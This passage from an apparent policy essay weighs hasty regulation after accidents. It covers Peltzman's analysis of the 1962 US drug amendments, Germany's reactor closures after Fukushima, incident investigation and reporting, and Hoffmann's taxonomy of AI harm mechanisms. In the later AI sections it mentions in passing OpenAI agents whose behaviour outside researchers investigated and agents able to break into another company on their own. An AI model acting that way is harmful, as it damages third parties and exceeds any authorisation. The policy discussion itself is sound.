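| New chemical entities | 39.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
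| Other new drugs | 303.0 | 351.5 | 239.3 | 120.0 | 68.8 |

The FDA objected that the decline had begun before the amendments, and the number of new entities had indeed fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before them. Peltzman had anticipated this objection with a model that predicted the number from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already available. The model reproduced the earlier fall and predicted a recovery to about 41 a year. The actual figure was about 16, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

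That is a lot to conclude from a model with four fitted numbers and 15 years of data. A comparison with Britain is more persuasive. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71. Paperwork had certainly grown. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for one new drug in 1958 and slightly more than 72,000 for an anaesthetic ten years later.

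Losing new drugs is harmful only if they would have been useful. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors into prescribing useless drugs, the doctors would have found out and stopped. But demand for drugs introduced in the years before 1962 had hardly weakened four years after launch. He therefore estimated that a year's new drugs caused $0.4 million of waste in their first year, against $43 million in benefits to consumers. Overall, he estimated that the amendments cost consumers about $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

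The weak step is the assumption that doctors find out whether a drug works. Most colds get better anyway, so a worthless cold remedy can keep its reputation for decades. Seidman argues more generally that a doctor who runs no large controlled experiments won't learn much from experience. Peltzman did check the result against expert opinion, using the lists of drugs that Illinois and California would pay for under public assistance. The Illinois list included 31% of the drugs introduced before the law and 27% of those introduced after it. The California list included 43% and 29%. If the law had kept out bad drugs, the lists should have included a larger share of the later ones.

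Panels from the National Academy of Sciences later made a much larger check. They reviewed the drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, which the amendments also covered. By 1984 the review had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with the rest undecided. So about 31% of the products lacked good evidence that they worked. That share is hard to reconcile with an estimate of almost no waste, although the review counted products rather than sales. Judging by the table, most of the products must have been combinations or copies rather than new entities.

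Senate hearings in 1973 did little to settle the debate over Peltzman's work. Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs sold in Britain, practolol and oxprenolol, but declined to vouch for any drug because he was an economist, not a pharmacologist. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared Britain and the United States drug by drug and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained. But practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it in the mid-1970s.

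Some of the loss also came from how the FDA applied the law. It approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and some of its staff told Seidman that a single suspicious official had been able to block approval. The agency then changed its procedures, and in 1974 Wardell told Congress that it had improved markedly. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The companies still ran large trials to show that the vaccines worked. Much of the harm from drug regulation may therefore come from delays that are not needed to prove that a drug works.

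The amendments probably deprived patients of some good drugs and certainly exposed many bad ones, and Peltzman's figures cannot show which effect was larger. Coffee could cite Peltzman's own view that Congress would probably not have acted without thalidomide. Romano could reply that Congress adopted an expensive requirement that the accident did nothing to justify. Both would be right, but the requirement had a separate justification in Kefauver's evidence about useless drugs, which the later review largely confirmed.

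### Germany's reactors after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and a tsunami flooded its backup generators. Without power to cool their fuel, three reactors melted down. Within days Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered Germany's seven oldest working reactors to shut down for three months. That summer a new law permanently closed those seven and an eighth that was already out of service, and set deadlines for closing the other nine.

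No tsunami of that kind threatens Germany, and most of its reactors were of a different type from those at Fukushima. But any large reactor needs cooling after it stops, and a river flood or a storm could also cut off the power for that cooling. The government's Reactor Safety Commission reported in May that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. A separate ethics commission still advised closing them all within a decade. The government already had the safety commission's findings when it legislated, and it chose the wider rule.

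The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated what this cost. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of how power plants ran, and used it to predict which plants would have produced Germany's electricity if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Their 2019 working paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of that came from air pollution, which they estimated had killed about 1,100 additional people a year. The version published in 2022 gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion.

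A rough calculation shows how dangerous the reactors would have had to be for the closures to save lives. Suppose that a major accident would eventually kill 10,000 people. The annual chance of one would have to be

1,100 / 10,000 = 0.11, or 11%,

which is far higher than anyone's estimate for German reactors. An accident would also make land uninhabitable and uproot whole towns, so deaths are not the only consideration, but the gap is very large.

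The most serious objection is that Germany might have closed its reactors at about the same time without Fukushima. A 2002 law limited how much more electricity each reactor could generate, which would have closed the last of them in about 2022. Merkel's government extended their lives by an average of 12 years only in the autumn of 2010, and several of the oldest had nearly used up their original allowance by the time of the accident. The closures after Fukushima came many years earlier than the 2010 extension allowed, but close to the dates expected under the 2002 law. The economists' figures are good evidence about the cost of closing reactors early, but how much of that cost to attribute to the accident depends on whether the extension would have lasted.

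German wind and solar power grew by more than nuclear power shrank, as defenders also point out, but the same wind and solar power could have replaced more coal if the reactors had kept running. Estimates of deaths from air pollution depend on assumptions about how much harm small doses do, so the estimate of 1,100 deaths could be far off. It would have to be off by a factor of about a hundred to reverse the conclusion about lives.

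Sunstein's theory explains why the deaths from extra coal smoke had so little influence. He suggests that people pay more attention to probability when the downsides of ignoring it are "on screen". In Germany these deaths were off screen because the victims died of ordinary heart and lung disease and nobody could name them, whereas everyone could picture a meltdown.

### Finding the cause before writing the rule

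Balleisen and colleagues recommend that governments set up permanent investigative agencies whose experts can identify the causes of a crisis and suggest policies. NTSB investigators showed the value of such agencies when they traced the Tempe crash to human inattention as well as faulty software.

They took 20 months to publish their findings. METR and Redwood Research explained the behaviour of OpenAI's agents within weeks, but their agreement with the company kept them from judging its safeguards. A permanent agency with legal powers would not need such an agreement.

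The delay matters less if regulators can act in the meantime. A temporary order against the system involved in the accident places no burden on other companies. Where a shared cause seems likely, a short hold on the whole suspect class, like the FDA's 2003 hold on retroviral gene therapy trials, can protect people while investigators establish the cause. If Coffee is right, the danger is that the public will lose interest before the report appears while the industry stays engaged. A legislature could guard against this by committing in advance to vote on the investigators' recommendations within a fixed time.

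The German case shows that lawmakers may still choose a wider rule after an investigation, but the investigation makes them explain why, as the ethics commission tried to do.

### Drawing the boundary around a mechanism

"AI" is a poor category for a safety rule because AI systems do harm in such different ways. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hoffmann (2025) derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents, then checked them against a random sample of 200. Three are intentional: systems built to do harm, misuse of systems built for something else, and attacks on systems. The other three are errors by the AI, failures of the people overseeing it, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but in the wrong setting.

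Each kind of harm needs a different remedy. Better security reduces misuse and attacks but doesn't prevent integration harm, such as a shop's search engine promoting popular books full of false claims about vaccines. Testing reduces errors but doesn't make supervisors more alert. An American testing company used voice recognition to catch people who sat an English test for someone else, and the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two staff members had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, but they still rejected more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government cancelled visas on that basis. More testing might have revealed the software's fault, but a rule requiring human review would have changed nothing, because the company already had it.

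Hoffmann also found that harm had so far been only weakly related to a model's capability. Many incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems. The Arkansas care algorithm, for instance, made errors that affected more than 19% of people in the programme. Rules that apply only above some amount of computing power, as those in the AI Kill Switch Act in effect would, exclude all such systems.

This finding needs caution because the incidents come from a database that relies on news coverage, and they happened before agents could break into another company on their own. Simple systems are also far more common, so they could cause most incidents even if each powerful system were much more dangerous. A threshold for computing power can be a sensible way to choose which systems need secure testing, but it is a bad way to choose which ones need an appeals procedure.

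A legislature can immediately write a rule based on function, such as one that covers any system that edits photographs of real people. A rule based on a shared cause has to wait until somebody has found the cause, and lawyers will also argue about whether a particular product shares it. Lawmakers in a hurry could start with a function and let the regulator exempt products shown to lack the flaw, which is close to Romano's proposal for waivers. Small companies would then bear the cost of proving that their products qualify, unless the regulator exempted whole types of product at once.

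### Reporting incidents across an industry

Hoffmann argues that comprehensive incident reporting would let governments learn faster and notice new dangers sooner. A reporting requirement is also one of the least burdensome rules for companies that have done nothing wrong, since they must provide information but don't have to change their products.

The evidence for reporting rules comes mostly from individual cases, and some of them show how such rules fail. American gene therapy researchers mostly ignored their duty to report harm to the NIH until Jesse Gelsinger died. But once the reports arrived, the NIH could judge the adenovirus trials on evidence instead of having to stop or trust them all.

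Reporting holds up no products, but it takes a long time to produce reassurance. If a number of similar systems run for a year without a serious failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that the annual failure rate is below roughly three divided by that number. For 30 systems, the limit is

3 / 30 = 0.10, or 10%.

Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 300 system-years without a failure, or ten years for the same 30 systems. A product with millions of users builds up a record much faster, if companies report usage as well as failures. Most AI incident databases list accidents without measuring usage, so they can't be used for this calculation. Reporting is therefore better for finding a shared cause quickly than for showing which systems don't have it.

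### When to look at a rule again

Review dates are attractive after an accident mainly because they do not delay a rule. But companies may put off expensive changes if they expect the rule to lapse, and the reviews take up legislators' time. States' enthusiasm for reviewing their agencies had faded by 1990 because of the time it took, though more than 20 still do it. Romano acknowledges that research on the results is limited and mostly qualitative, and that legislators who have moved on to other matters may not review a rule seriously.

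Five or six years also looks too short. On Romano's timetable, lawmakers would have reviewed the 1962 drug amendments by 1968. They would have seen that there were fewer new drugs, but Peltzman's estimate came five years later and the full results for the older drugs came sixteen years later. The estimate of deaths from Germany's closures came eight years after the decision. Early reviews would have relied largely on arguments from the affected industries, which is what Coffee fears.

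Permanent rules have the opposite problem. The EU took eight years to change its treatment of gene-edited plants after the 2018 court ruling, and nothing in the old law forced anyone to reconsider it sooner. A compromise would require an independent review and a vote after about eight or ten years, with the rule staying in force unless lawmakers chose to change it. This would lose some of the pressure that makes Romano's proposal attractive, but a useful rule would not lapse because one chamber was busy or hostile that year. The law should also specify from the start what data the reviewers will need, because a regulator that begins collecting data in the eighth year will have nothing from before the rule for comparison.
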